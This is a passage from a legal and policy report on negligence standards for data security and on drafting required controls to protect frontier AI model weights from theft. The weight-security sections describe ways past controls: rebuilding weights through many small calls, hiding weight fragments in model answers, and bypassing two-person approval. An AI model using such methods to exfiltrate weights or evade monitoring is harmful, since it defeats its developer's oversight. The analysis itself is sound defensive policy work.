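Hand put no figures into the formula. He held only that, in a crowded wartime harbour where crews were constantly shifting barges, the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. This bargee had made up his excuse, so the owner could recover only two-thirds of the loss from the sinking. Hand left open whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night, and thought custom might settle it.

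Hand also came to doubt how precisely anyone could apply the formula. The *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021) recounts that he acknowledged in a 1949 case that such a formula had "inherent uncertainties", though he still thought it helped to identify which factor would decide a case. The Sedona Conference, the American legal research institute behind the *Commentary*, has since built a test for data security on the formula.

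Even without exact figures, the formula shows that a customer cannot win just by proving that a thief got in, because preventing some thefts costs more than it is worth. It also shows that a low chance of theft does not by itself excuse a company's failure to use a control, since a cheap precaution may still be necessary when the possible harm is very large.

### Industry custom

Fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*, Hand had considered whether the law can require a precaution that a whole industry omits. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no reliable radio receivers, so their masters missed the storm warnings. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) upheld a finding that the tugs were unseaworthy. Some tugs carried radios and others did not, so there was no settled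 custom. But Hand added that even a general practice of going without radios would not have been a complete defence, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

American courts still follow this approach. Whether a company matched its competitors' practices is evidence of whether it was careful, but it doesn't settle the case. If a claimant shows that a company lacked a control that industry custom called for, the Sedona Conference would require the company to justify the omission. It would give less weight to a company's evidence that it followed custom, since the whole industry may have lagged.

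A company that departed from custom can argue that the custom is unwise, that its own risks are smaller or different, that it used something equally effective, or that the control's burden would have been at least as great as its benefit. The Sedona Conference gives the example of a hospital whose doctors took tablets holding patient records to remote clinics. One doctor lost a tablet that did not require multi-factor authentication, although the industry customarily used it. The hospital argued that if it had required multi-factor authentication, unreliable internet connections would sometimes have locked doctors out of the records, leading them to give patients the wrong treatment.

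A practice counts as a custom only if it is widespread, or so well known that a company should be aware of it. In a case about the Staten Island Ferry, the precautions of one comparable ferry operator were not enough to establish a custom. A published standard does not create a custom either if hardly anyone follows it. If two out of five frontier developers required two people to approve every export of weights, a court would probably not call that a custom, but a claimant could still cite the practice to show that the control was available and affordable.

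In its influential summary of negligence law, the American Law Institute says that an industry's customs may reflect the wishes of its customers, who can take their money elsewhere, but that the industry has less reason to protect strangers. People harmed by a thief's use of a stolen model are likely to be strangers to its developer, so the industry's usual practice is weaker evidence of reasonable care towards them.

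### Expert witnesses and broken rules

A claimant has to tell the court what the company should have done differently. In *Silverpop Systems v. Leading Market Technologies* (2016), a business sued its service provider after a breach and lost before trial because it had no evidence of the standards ordinarily followed in the provider's industry. Experts usually supply this evidence. They can describe what similar companies do, what a control costs, and how likely the breach would have been with and without it.

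A claimant can prove carelessness more easily if the company also broke a specific legal rule. Many states have a doctrine called negligence per se, under which a court takes the standard of care from the statute or regulation and treats breaking it as carelessness. In some states that conclusion is final, but California, New York and Georgia let the defendant rebut it. The Sedona Conference prefers allowing rebuttal for data security, because technology can change faster than the rules. A company could then excuse a missing control by proving that it would have cost at least as much as it was worth.

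Under this doctrine, it matters whether a list of controls is law or only guidance. A Massachusetts company that lost an unencrypted laptop would have broken a regulation, which can create the presumption. Ignoring the 20 controls that Kamala Harris recommended in California cannot create it, because they were only guidance. If a legislature enacted a list of controls for weights, people harmed after a theft might be able to rely on it in their own lawsuits, even if the legislature had intended only the state to enforce it. Drafters would need to decide whether to allow this.

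A statute that requires only fair or reasonable conduct helps a claimant less than one with specific requirements. Federal judges in Georgia have let claimants suing Equifax and the restaurant chain Arby's base negligence per se claims on Section 5 of the FTC Act. A federal appeals court rejected such a claim against the grocery company Supervalu, partly because Congress had left enforcement of the Act to the FTC alone. Even where a court allows the claim, the claimant still has to show which security practices were unfair, and that dispute is much the same as one over whether security was reasonable.

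### The Sedona Conference's test

Hand's formula suits a barge that had no attendant at all. A company that suffers a breach usually has dozens of controls, and the parties argue about whether it needed another. A Sedona Conference working group that included judges and practising lawyers therefore rewrote the formula to compare the security a company had with the security it would have had after a particular change. Security is unreasonable if

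*B*₂ − *B*₁ < (*P* × *H*)₁ − (*P* × *H*)₂

where

- *B* is the burden of security on the company and others
- *P* is the probability of harm
- *H* is the size of the harm
- the subscript 1 marks the controls the company had at the time
- the subscript 2 marks the alternative, with a control added or changed

The left side is the added burden of the new control. The right side is the resulting reduction in expected harm.

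The burden of a control includes any loss of service to customers and any new risk the control creates. Encrypting traffic between two computers, for example, can hide an attack as well as the data. Harm to people other than the claimant counts only if the jurisdiction's law allows compensation for it. A court should apply the test using what the company knew or could reasonably have known when it was allegedly careless, which in a breach case is usually the time of the breach. A good control that staff never properly put into practice does not help the company.

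One example from the Sedona Conference is a start-up with 22 employees and mortgage records on about 20 million borrowers. In 2019 a security test reveals a flaw in the software its customers use to fetch data. The company thinks the flaw is hard to exploit and postpones the repair until scheduled maintenance in July 2020. In December 2019 an attacker uses the flaw to steal borrowers' records, demands about $250,000, and publishes the records when the company ignores him.

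The borrowers' expert puts the likely harm to consumers at $740,000. She estimates the chance of a harmful breach before July 2020 at 12.2 per cent with the flaw and 1.7 per cent without it. An immediate repair would therefore have reduced expected harm by

(0.122 × $740,000) − (0.017 × $740,000) = $77,700.

An emergency repair would have cost $5,000 more than a scheduled one. The company's expert adds that it had a 59 per cent chance of taking the service offline for two days, and that customers get $35,000 of value from the service each day. That makes the added burden

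$5,000 + (0.59 × 2 × $35,000) = $46,300.

The burden is smaller than the benefit, so the company's security was unreasonable. But the result depends heavily on the expert's estimate of the harm, which was $740,000, or less than four cents for each borrower on file. If the estimate had been $400,000, the benefit would have been only $42,000 and the company would have won.

Estimates of probability can matter even more. In another example, a sophisticated attacker steals the records of 2.5 million patients from a medical laboratory through a billing manager's computer. The laboratory had left that computer less secure than the others because its largest client's billing software would not run otherwise. Both sides agree that a breach would do $10 million of harm, and that securing the computer would have lost the laboratory that client and about $1.8 million a year in profit. They disagree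 only about how much securing the computer would have reduced the risk.

| | State attorneys general | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a harmful breach, computer as it was | 29.2% | 13.2% |
| Yearly chance, computer secured | 1% | 10.5% |
| Expected harm avoided in a year | $2,820,000 | $270,000 |
| Burden in that year | about $1.8 million | about $1.8 million |
| Result | Unreasonable | Reasonable |

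Securing the computer is worth the cost only if it cuts the yearly risk by about 18 percentage points, so the case depends on which side's estimates the judge believes. The Eleventh Circuit imagined a similar dispute between experts in LabMD, although the test at least narrows the dispute to one number.

The Sedona Conference anticipates the objection that judges could reach any result they liked by choosing the right probability. It replies that security specialists have established methods for estimating likelihood. This is a fair answer for common attacks, which leave plenty of data, but it is weaker for rare attacks by skilled groups. A calculation can also hurt a company's case before a jury, because jurors may resent the company for putting a price on other people's injuries.

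The laboratory had made a more basic mistake before the breach. Its yearly risk assessments counted the money the laboratory might lose but left out the harm to patients. A frontier developer would make the same mistake if it valued its weights only at the cost of training them.

The test is a proposal that no court has to follow, but it is close to the cost-benefit analysis the Third Circuit described in Wyndham.

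### Patco and Choice Escrow

Two federal appeals courts have ruled on whether a bank's security was good enough to make a customer bear the loss from an online theft. Both courts had to decide whether the security was "commercially reasonable", the test in Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted for business payments. The bank normally bears the loss if it makes a payment that the customer did not authorise. It can shift the loss to the customer if the two had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith.

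A judge, not a jury, decides whether a security procedure was commercially reasonable. The judge considers the customer's wishes, the customer's circumstances as the bank knew them, the alternatives the bank offered, and the procedures that similar banks and customers generally use. The procedure does not have to be the best available.

| | Patco v. People's United Bank | Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth |
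|---|---|---|
| Theft | Six transfers in May 2009, totalling $588,851 | One transfer in March 2010, of $440,000 |
| Loss after recoveries | $345,444 | $440,000 |
| Controls in use | Passwords, device recognition, risk scores, security questions, a payment threshold for those questions, blocking of known fraudsters | Passwords, device recognition with security questions for unfamiliar computers |
| Controls not in use | Review of risky payments, calls to the customer, password-generating tokens | Approval by a second person and daily limits, both of which the customer declined |
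| Ruling | Not commercially reasonable | Commercially reasonable |

Patco, a small building company in Maine, used online banking mainly to pay its staff. It made these payments weekly, usually on Fridays, always from its own office computers, and never for more than $36,634.74. The bank's software gave every payment a risk score out of 1,000, and Patco's usually fell between 10 and 214. On 7 May 2009 thieves used an employee's password and the answers to her security questions to send $56,594 to people Patco had never paid. The payment came from an unfamiliar device and scored 790. Nobody at the bank looked at the score or called Patco, and the payment went through. The thieves continued for a week, until Patco received a letter about bounced payments.

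In the First Circuit's *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012), the bank's worst decision was to ask security questions for every payment. It had been asking them when a payment was risky or above $100,000, but in June 2008 it lowered that threshold to $1. Patco's staff then had to type their answers each time, which gave any malware recording their keystrokes far more chances to capture them. The change also made the risk scores almost useless, because a suspicious payment now triggered only the same questions as an ordinary one.

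The bank had reason to know that its security questions were not enough. The company behind the risk-scoring system had warned in 2005 against asking them frequently, and the bank had already seen at least two frauds in which thieves gave the right answers. Patco's expert testified that all her other banking clients with the same software reviewed risky payments manually or took another extra precaution. The judges stressed that the bank's failures "taken as a whole", rather than any single failure, made its security unreasonable. The FTC uses almost the same phrase in its complaints.

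Day Pitney's *Court Rules Bank's Security Procedures Were Not Commercially Reasonable* (2012) notes that the bank lost even though the authentication technology it had chosen fully complied with federal guidance. The appeals court overturned the judgment for the bank but did not award Patco its money. The court sent the case back, leaving open what duties Patco itself had. It was also unclear whether malware had caused the theft, because Patco's virus scan had deleted the evidence.

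Choice Escrow, a Missouri company, held buyers' money until property sales closed. Its bank, BancorpSouth, offered "dual control", which requires a second employee to approve each payment, but Choice signed a waiver declining it. In November 2009, Choice forwarded the bank a warning about email scams and asked whether it could limit transfers abroad. The bank replied that it couldn't block only foreign transfers and again recommended dual control. Choice declined because one employee was often alone in the office. Four months later, a virus captured an employee's login and imitated her computer, and a thief sent $440,000 to Cyprus.

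In *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), the Eighth Circuit counted dual control as part of the bank's security even though Choice had never used it. Article 4A allows this when a customer refuses a reasonable procedure and agrees in writing to be bound by payments made without it. Choice argued that dual control did not suit its small office, but the court answered that one employee could enter a payment in the morning and another could approve it in the afternoon.

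Both sides accepted the 2005 federal guidance as the industry standard, but the judges also recognised that by 2010 criminals could imitate a customer's computer, so a password and device recognition might no longer be enough. Dual control addressed this newer threat because a thief would have had to compromise two employees.

Choice also argued that a person at the bank should have reviewed every payment for anything unusual. The court refused to require this of a bank with about 400,000 checking-account customers. Choice's own expert had said only that such reviews could be very effective, and conceded that dual control could be reasonable. On the separate question of good faith, the judges accepted evidence about normal practice from a senior vice president at the bank, because expert testimony is only one way to prove an industry's standards.

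Patco's bank, People's United, had more controls in operation than BancorpSouth was using on Choice's account, yet People's United lost its case and BancorpSouth won. The judges looked at how the controls worked together against the kind of attack that occurred, and at who had decided not to use the missing control. People's United had ignored its own warnings, while Choice had refused the control most likely to have prevented its loss. A developer that lost its weights could not use BancorpSouth's defence against the public, because the public was never offered a choice about its security.

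### Why few consumer cases get this far

Patco and Choice had each lost a definite sum, had contracts with their banks, and could rely on a statute specifying who bears the loss. People whose personal records leak usually lack some or all of these advantages.

Victims of a data breach may have trouble suing in federal court, where a claimant needs *standing*, which requires a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists. The Supreme Court held that 6,332 of them could not sue for damages, because the bureau had not sent their reports to anyone. People whose records have leaked but who have not yet been defrauded face a similar objection, and courts differ on how much misuse a claimant must show. State courts can set their own rules on standing. California's fixed damages also help claimants because, as a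 note on JD Supra observes, consumers often suffer no injury in a breach.

Courts also disagree about whether a company has a duty to protect people's data, and a court that finds no duty never considers how good the security was. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court recognised a duty in *Dittman v. University of Pittsburgh Medical Center* (2018), where an employer had required staff to hand over personal information and then stored it on an internet-connected system without proper encryption. An Illinois appeals court had found no such duty in 2010, and a 2019 ruling by Georgia's Supreme Court appears to reject one there.

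Other claims are blocked by the *economic loss rule*, which in many states bars negligence claims for financial losses unless the claimant also suffered physical injury or property damage. The rule keeps people from using negligence law to get around their contracts, and keeps one accident from leading to an unlimited number of claims for lost money. But most losses from a data breach are financial, such as bank charges and the cost of credit monitoring. The Pennsylvania court allowed the *Dittman* claim because the employer's duty did not come from a contract. Other states apply the rule more strictly. If a thief used a stolen model to physically injure someone, the rule would not apply, but the victim would still have to connect the injury to the developer's poor security.

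Claims that survive these objections often settle. As in Wyndham, a judge asked to dismiss a claim considers only whether the allegations describe security that might be unreasonable. In a 2016 case against the hotel group Starwood, an allegation that it had not used industry-standard encryption was enough for the case to continue. Both sides then have good reasons to settle, because the company faces an expensive search of its records and perhaps millions of claimants, while the claimants have to prove that a fraud came from this breach and not another. Equifax settled with consumers in 2019, the year a judge allowed much of their case to go ahead.

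### The European rule on proof

European law makes it easier for a claimant to get a court to consider whether security was adequate. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to protect personal data. As in American law, what is appropriate depends on the risks, the available technology and the cost.

In July 2019 news media reported that hackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's tax agency, and that data on more than 6 million people had appeared online. One woman sued for 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared that someone might misuse her data, blackmail her or kidnap her. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had neglected its security. Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret the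 GDPR. *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024) describes the CJEU's ruling as its first specifically on those requirements.

In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), case C-340/21, the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, because the GDPR requires companies and public bodies to manage the risk of breaches, not eliminate it. But the court also held that the *controller*, the organisation that decides how and why to use the data, must prove that its measures were appropriate. The judges reasoned that if victims had to prove that the measures were inappropriate, their right to compensation would lose much of its effect.

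National courts must assess an organisation's security measures in two stages. They first identify the risks of a breach, including how likely and serious each one is, and then decide whether the measures suited those risks. A good written plan is not enough, because courts must examine how the organisation applied the measures and what effect the measures had in practice. A judge need not order an expert report in every case, and a recent review by an independent authority might make one unnecessary. If there is a favourable expert report, the judge must not treat it as settling the matter.

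The tax agency also could not escape liability merely because outsiders had attacked it. It would have to show that any failure in its security had not caused the woman's loss. The CJEU also decided that fear of misuse can itself be damage that deserves compensation, according to its press release, *Cybercrime* (2023). Someone in her position would have found it much harder to establish standing in an American federal court. The CJEU left the Bulgarian courts to decide whether the agency's security had been appropriate.

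The burden of proof can decide a case when only one side has the evidence. The claimant in *Silverpop* lost because it had not shown what good security looked like. Under the European rule, the company that suffered the breach would have had to show that its security was good. After a theft of weights, the developer would hold the access logs, network plans and records of who approved each transfer. California's attorney general has already complained that OpenAI gave him little in response to subpoenas. A legislature could keep the word "reasonable" and still require the developer to prove that its measures met the standard. A developer with poor records would then be likely to lose, so developers would have a reason to keep good ones before any theft.

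## What would a list of required controls for model weights contain?

A developer that has to prove its security was adequate needs a standard to measure it against. The most detailed public attempt at one for model weights is still RAND's 2024 report, which sorts defences into five security levels according to the attackers they are meant to stop.

### RAND's five security levels

The levels are based on experts' estimates of how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed with each of the 38 methods of attack against an average technology company with basic security. The experts put the chance of succeeding by bribing an employee at 60 to 80 per cent for the grade that includes leading criminal groups, and at over 80 per cent for the best-resourced state operations.

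Each of RAND's levels includes all the measures in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, 256-bit encryption, an outside penetration test |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, no direct reading of the weights, staff screening, two independent layers of security |
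| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outbound data, confidential computing, about 100 security staff, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated networks, armed guards, eight layers |

A layer of security counts as independent only if it should still hold after an attacker has broken all the others. Extra layers against hackers do not make up for a gap elsewhere, such as an unguarded copy of the weights on a test machine.

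Some of these measures are precise enough to copy into a statute. RAND's SL3, for example, gives a company two days to install critical updates on employees' devices and seven days on production systems, whereas Massachusetts requires "reasonably up-to-date" security patches. Other measures, such as promoting a "security mindset", could hardly be tested. RAND described its levels as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels, where the danger is greatest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

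### Fewer copies and less outbound data

Every additional copy of the weights needs protection. At SL2, a company must either prevent stray copies or search for them regularly. At SL3, it must keep the weights in a few centrally managed places, and researchers cannot make copies themselves. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new copy. RAND suggests limiting the ability to make copies to at most 20 people. Under these rules, the engineer who copied weights to a test machine would have needed approval first.

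SL3 also stops authorised users from reading the weights directly. Users instead work through software that performs limited tasks, such as running the model on some text and returning its answer. The security team has to check that nobody can abuse these tasks. If a function returned one weight at a time, for example, a program could call it billions of times and rebuild the whole model.

Researchers who need more freedom could run any code on a server that returns very little data. At RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes per hour, a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years to extract. A thief may not need the whole file, because developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits and a version with 4 bits per weight can still perform well. That version would be 250 gigabytes and take 71 years to extract, which is still far too long to be useful.

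RAND's alternative, a monthly quota for each researcher, is much looser. At one gigabyte a month, one researcher would need about 21 years to remove the smaller copy. But RAND would allow about 50 such accounts, and a thief who controlled all of them could finish in five months. The company would therefore need to monitor total traffic as well as each researcher's.

At SL4, the limit applies to every connection from a weight store to the outside world, and hardware enforces it. A low-capacity cable, for example, cannot exceed its capacity even if a hacker controls the software at both ends. RAND suggests a total limit of perhaps 5 per cent of the weights' size per year, but notes that setting the figure needs more research.

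The experts argued heatedly about these limits, and a rough calculation shows why. An annual limit of 5 per cent of a terabyte is 50 gigabytes, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second. If each token of text takes up four bytes, the weight store could send out only about 400 tokens a second, enough for perhaps a dozen simultaneous chatbot conversations. If a legislature copied the 5 per cent figure without exempting answers sent to customers, no developer could run a popular service from one store.

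An exception also creates a risk, because a hacker could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the answers leaving a server are ones the model would have produced. This is meant to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years, which might give a developer time to notice but would not make theft impossible.

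### Two-person approval and staff screening

SL3 requires at least two people to approve any change to the code that protects the weights. RAND warns that people can get around this rule if the system has a "force submit" option or if they can edit files outside the normal process. A hacker who controls two employees' computers could also propose a change on one and approve it on the other overnight. SL4 therefore adds a delay of at least 24 hours, so that other staff can see the change and block it.

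Screening is meant to keep dishonest or vulnerable people from getting access. RAND's SL3 requires background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. It also requires training in how to report suspicious behaviour. A US Defense Department study gives some support for this training. It found that in almost 40 per cent of cases where employees were convicted of taking information, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The study's figure does not show how many honest employees also worried their colleagues.

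For SL4, RAND bases its staff vetting on the programme that vets Americans who work with nuclear weapons. A private company cannot fully copy that programme because it lacks a government's access to intelligence records. RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless at most a few dozen people have access, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

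### Confidential computing

Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip must normally decrypt them to run the model, and someone who controls the machine may then be able to copy them. Confidential computing addresses this by decrypting the weights only inside a sealed part of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment. The chip first proves cryptographically which code it is running, and it receives the decryption key only if that code is on an approved list. The approved code can return the model's answers but not the weights or the key.

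RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this control, although in mid-2024 it was not ready for large-scale use on AI chips. Gaps remained in March 2026. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, note that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on a separate processor, and that commercial products do not claim to resist physical attacks. They also describe how an attacker could combine several approved operations to extract data that no single operation would reveal.

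For SL5, RAND proposes a tamper-proof device that stores the weights and can run or fine-tune the model but has no function for releasing them. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. *AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 research agenda, still treats similar hardware modules as something to develop. A statute could require confidential computing where suitable chips exist, but it could not sensibly require these devices yet.

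### Tests by outside attackers

SL2 requires an accredited outside firm to try to break into the system before the company considers it secure. SL3 makes this test much harder to pass. The company must pay an elite team enough to attempt complicated attacks, show the team the system's design and code, and give it an employee's login so that it can act as an insider. The team attacks each independent layer separately, and the whole system fails if any layer fails.

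At SL4 the company also tests its defenses as if an attacker were already inside. Test software in the weight store keeps trying to contact the internet, and a human team starts from the server that holds the weights and looks for a way to get data out. Unlike a checklist, these tests show directly whether the controls work together. But the results depend on the testers, and a law that required only "an outside test" would let a developer hire a cheap tester.

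### Drafts of a more complete standard

Thiergart and colleagues have since written a draft standard based on RAND's SL5. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse every requirement.

The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare. It would put training, research and internal use of the model on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, "weight enclaves" would hold the weights and run only code that staff had tested and signed. Each enclave would occupy a single site and meet some of the rules for rooms where US agencies handle classified intelligence. Large amounts of data would have to travel between enclaves on encrypted disks. The draft acknowledges that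 this may make training one model across several sites infeasible. It leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without the government's help.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard as an *overlay*, a set of additions to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. NIST deliberately left blanks in the catalogue for organisations to fill in. Its control on two-person approval, for example, applies to whatever "privileged commands and/or other actions" the organisation chooses. If a law required only this control, a developer could apply it to deleting user accounts but not to copying weights. The draft standard narrows the choice by emphasising operations on weights and their encryption keys, and it requires one of the two approvers to have passed the strictest vetting. It still leaves the exact list of operations to the company.

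NIST is preparing its own overlays for AI. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses, including one for developers. The project changed its name in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". So far NIST has released only a concept paper and an annotated outline, and the outline covers predictive AI, not the models that frontier developers build. In the outline, NIST (2026) assumes a breach would have a "moderate" impact. Weights that could help someone cause mass casualties would need a stricter starting point.

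### The AI Diffusion rule

The United States came closest to a binding list in January 2025, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion rule in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips and certain unpublished model weights anywhere in the world, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) explains. Its security conditions applied to *validated end users*, companies that BIS approved in advance to receive chips at data centres abroad. A developer that kept its chips and weights in the United States did not need this status, so the rule did not impose a general duty to protect weights.

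Approved companies had to meet a long list of conditions, which BIS built largely from existing standards:

- **General security:** compliance with NIST's SP 800-53, consistent with the strictest common baseline for federal cloud services (FedRAMP High), plus nine controls that the rule named individually
- **Classification:** the highest federal impact rating for advanced model weights
- **Buildings:** no windows around the servers, and either roving guards or an intrusion-detection system with a 15-minute response time
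- **Staff:** vetting for ties to sanctioned parties and to China and other countries under US arms embargoes, and an insider-threat programme
- **Checks:** a yearly attestation by an accredited outside assessor

To meet the conditions for the weights themselves, a company had to store them on devices that no other organisation used. It also had to review every interface that gave access to the weights, decide how much outbound data each one needed, and limit it to that amount. If that limit would still let someone extract the weights within six months, the interface could offer only narrow functions, such as answering prompts, and the company had to secure it against extraction.

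This six-month test was cleverly drafted. It let the company choose its own limit, as a management-based duty would, but imposed stricter requirements if the limit was high. For a one-terabyte model, the threshold would be about 64 kilobytes per second. The rule did not specify whether to use the size of the full model or that of a usable 4-bit copy, which would lower the threshold to about 16 kilobytes per second.

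The rule was less careful when it required companies to follow "all best practices" in a National Security Agency guidance sheet, which made binding some advice that was not written as law. It also relied on a strong sanction, since a company that broke the conditions could lose its access to chips.

BIS never had the chance to apply that sanction to the main security conditions. Companies had until January 2026 to comply with them, but in May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* still contained the conditions in August 2026. Commerce formally repealed the rule that November, as Gayed (2026) reports in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*.

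The November rule restored earlier licence requirements for chips and added new ones, including for data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to control remote access to chips and did not mention weight security. The United States therefore has a detailed draft list but no evidence of how companies would have complied with it.

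### The EU's duty and its code

The European Union combines a broad duty with a list. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable ones, to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act does not define "adequate", but a Code of Practice published in July 2025 provides much of the detail for companies that sign it.

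A signatory first sets a *security goal*, specifying the attackers its measures should stop. These must include outsiders not working for a state, insiders, and any other attackers it expects. It therefore cannot plan only for petty criminals, but it has some discretion over how far to plan for foreign intelligence services. SB 1047 left less discretion because it explicitly mentioned sophisticated actors.

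The signatory then implements the measures in an appendix to the code. Several resemble RAND's, including a register of every device and location that holds weights, encryption, limits on outbound data, background checks and outside reviews. The signatory may replace most of the measures with alternatives that achieve the same objective. For example, the register is meant to account for all copies of the weights. A signatory could replace it with software that tracks copies automatically, but not with better locks, because locks would not show how many copies exist.

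The code requires an alternative to serve the specific purpose of the measure it replaces, which is more demanding than a general allowance for "comparable" security. It still uses "as appropriate" for some measures, so disputes about adequacy remain possible.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the duty in Article 55 and show the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

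The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Until the Commission or a court decides a case about weight security, providers will have to judge for themselves how much protection is adequate.

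### What developers disclose

Public statements only partly show how many of these controls developers already use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that security varied across the industry. Some companies had committed to protecting their weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public commitment. It reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND had counted one or two irreversible leaks of leading models by 2024, so the two reports evidently classify those incidents differently.

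Anthropic has disclosed more than most developers. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, including two of RAND's central measures: two-person authorisation for access to weights and limits on outbound traffic from the systems that hold them. But that month it also narrowed its own security standard, which no longer required protection against insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 does require protection against insiders, so a company could use several SL3 controls without aiming to meet the whole level.

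Google DeepMind ties its plans to RAND's scale more directly. Its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommends security roughly in line with a particular RAND level for each dangerous capability it tracks. xAI said in 2025 that its security could stop motivated non-state attackers from stealing its models. Outsiders can use these statements to compare companies' ambitions, but not to find out how many people may copy the weights or how fast data can leave a server.

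SB 53 does not require developers to publish such figures. RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights suggests that most frontier developers may already have measures like those at its lower levels. If so, a law that listed only those measures would cost developers little and change little. Requirements at the upper levels would change more, but developers would need years of notice for some of them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years.

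### Turning one control into a legal requirement

The illustrative list at the start of this report would limit each server's outgoing traffic to one per cent of the size of the weights per day. That sounds strict, but a thief could extract a one-terabyte model from one server in 100 days. The 4-bit copy would take 25 days, or two and a half days if ten servers held the model and the thief used them all. A better version might read:

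> (a) In any 30-day period, the total data leaving a developer's weight stores, by network or on portable media, shall not exceed one per cent of the size of the weights, counted at four bits per weight.
>
> (b) Hardware that nobody can reconfigure remotely shall enforce the limit on network traffic.
>
> (c) Answers to users do not count towards the limit if they pass through an interface that returns only text and the developer checks them for hidden data.
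>
> (d) The head of security and one other authorised employee may together approve a larger encrypted transfer to another weight store.
>
> (e) Every six months, an independent tester shall try to exceed the limit from inside each weight store and report the result to the regulator.

For the one-terabyte model, clause (a) allows 2.5 gigabytes a month, so a thief would need about eight years to take the smaller copy. A limit based on the full file size would be 10 gigabytes a month, and the theft would take about two years. RAND would go further than clause (a) and assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file, which would reduce the limit to one gigabyte a month or less. Using four bits per weight is a compromise, and it lets an inspector calculate the limit without an expert.

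Applying a single limit to "all of a developer's weight stores" prevents a thief from multiplying the allowance by using several sites, but it penalises a large company with legitimate work at each one. The drafter could instead give each site its own limit and cap the number of sites. If the limit includes portable media, it also covers an engineer who walks out with a disk. No network device can prevent that, so the developer would also need guards, searches or locked equipment.

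Clause (c) contains the hardest choice. The rule would shut down public chatbots without this clause, but the clause exempts most of the data leaving the company, and the protection then depends on how well the developer checks for hidden data. The drafter could require a particular method of checking, which would be easy to inspect but might miss new ways of hiding data, or require an "effective" check, which would bring back the argument about what is reasonable.

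The drafter also has to decide what counts as a violation. If exceeding the limit by one byte is enough, a careful company could be liable because of a faulty meter. But if only theft counts, the state can't act until the weights have been stolen. Clause (e) allows a middle course, in which the state responds to a failed test by ordering the developer to fix the fault within days and penalizes the developer if it doesn't.

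## Does listing controls improve security?

A law that requires specific controls, such as a limit on outbound data, is worth enacting only if it makes developers harder to steal from than a law that requires only reasonable security. Nobody has tested this on AI developers. The little evidence that comes closest is from companies that hold personal data, take card payments or run power grids.

### Breaches in regulated and unregulated sectors

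Thaw (2014), in *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation*, compared two groups of American organisations using 2,107 data breaches from 2000 to 2010. Of these, 810 happened in health care and finance, where federal rules already required companies to assess their risks and write security plans. The other 1,297 happened in sectors that mostly had no such rules. In 2003, states also began to require organisations of every kind to notify people whose data they had lost.

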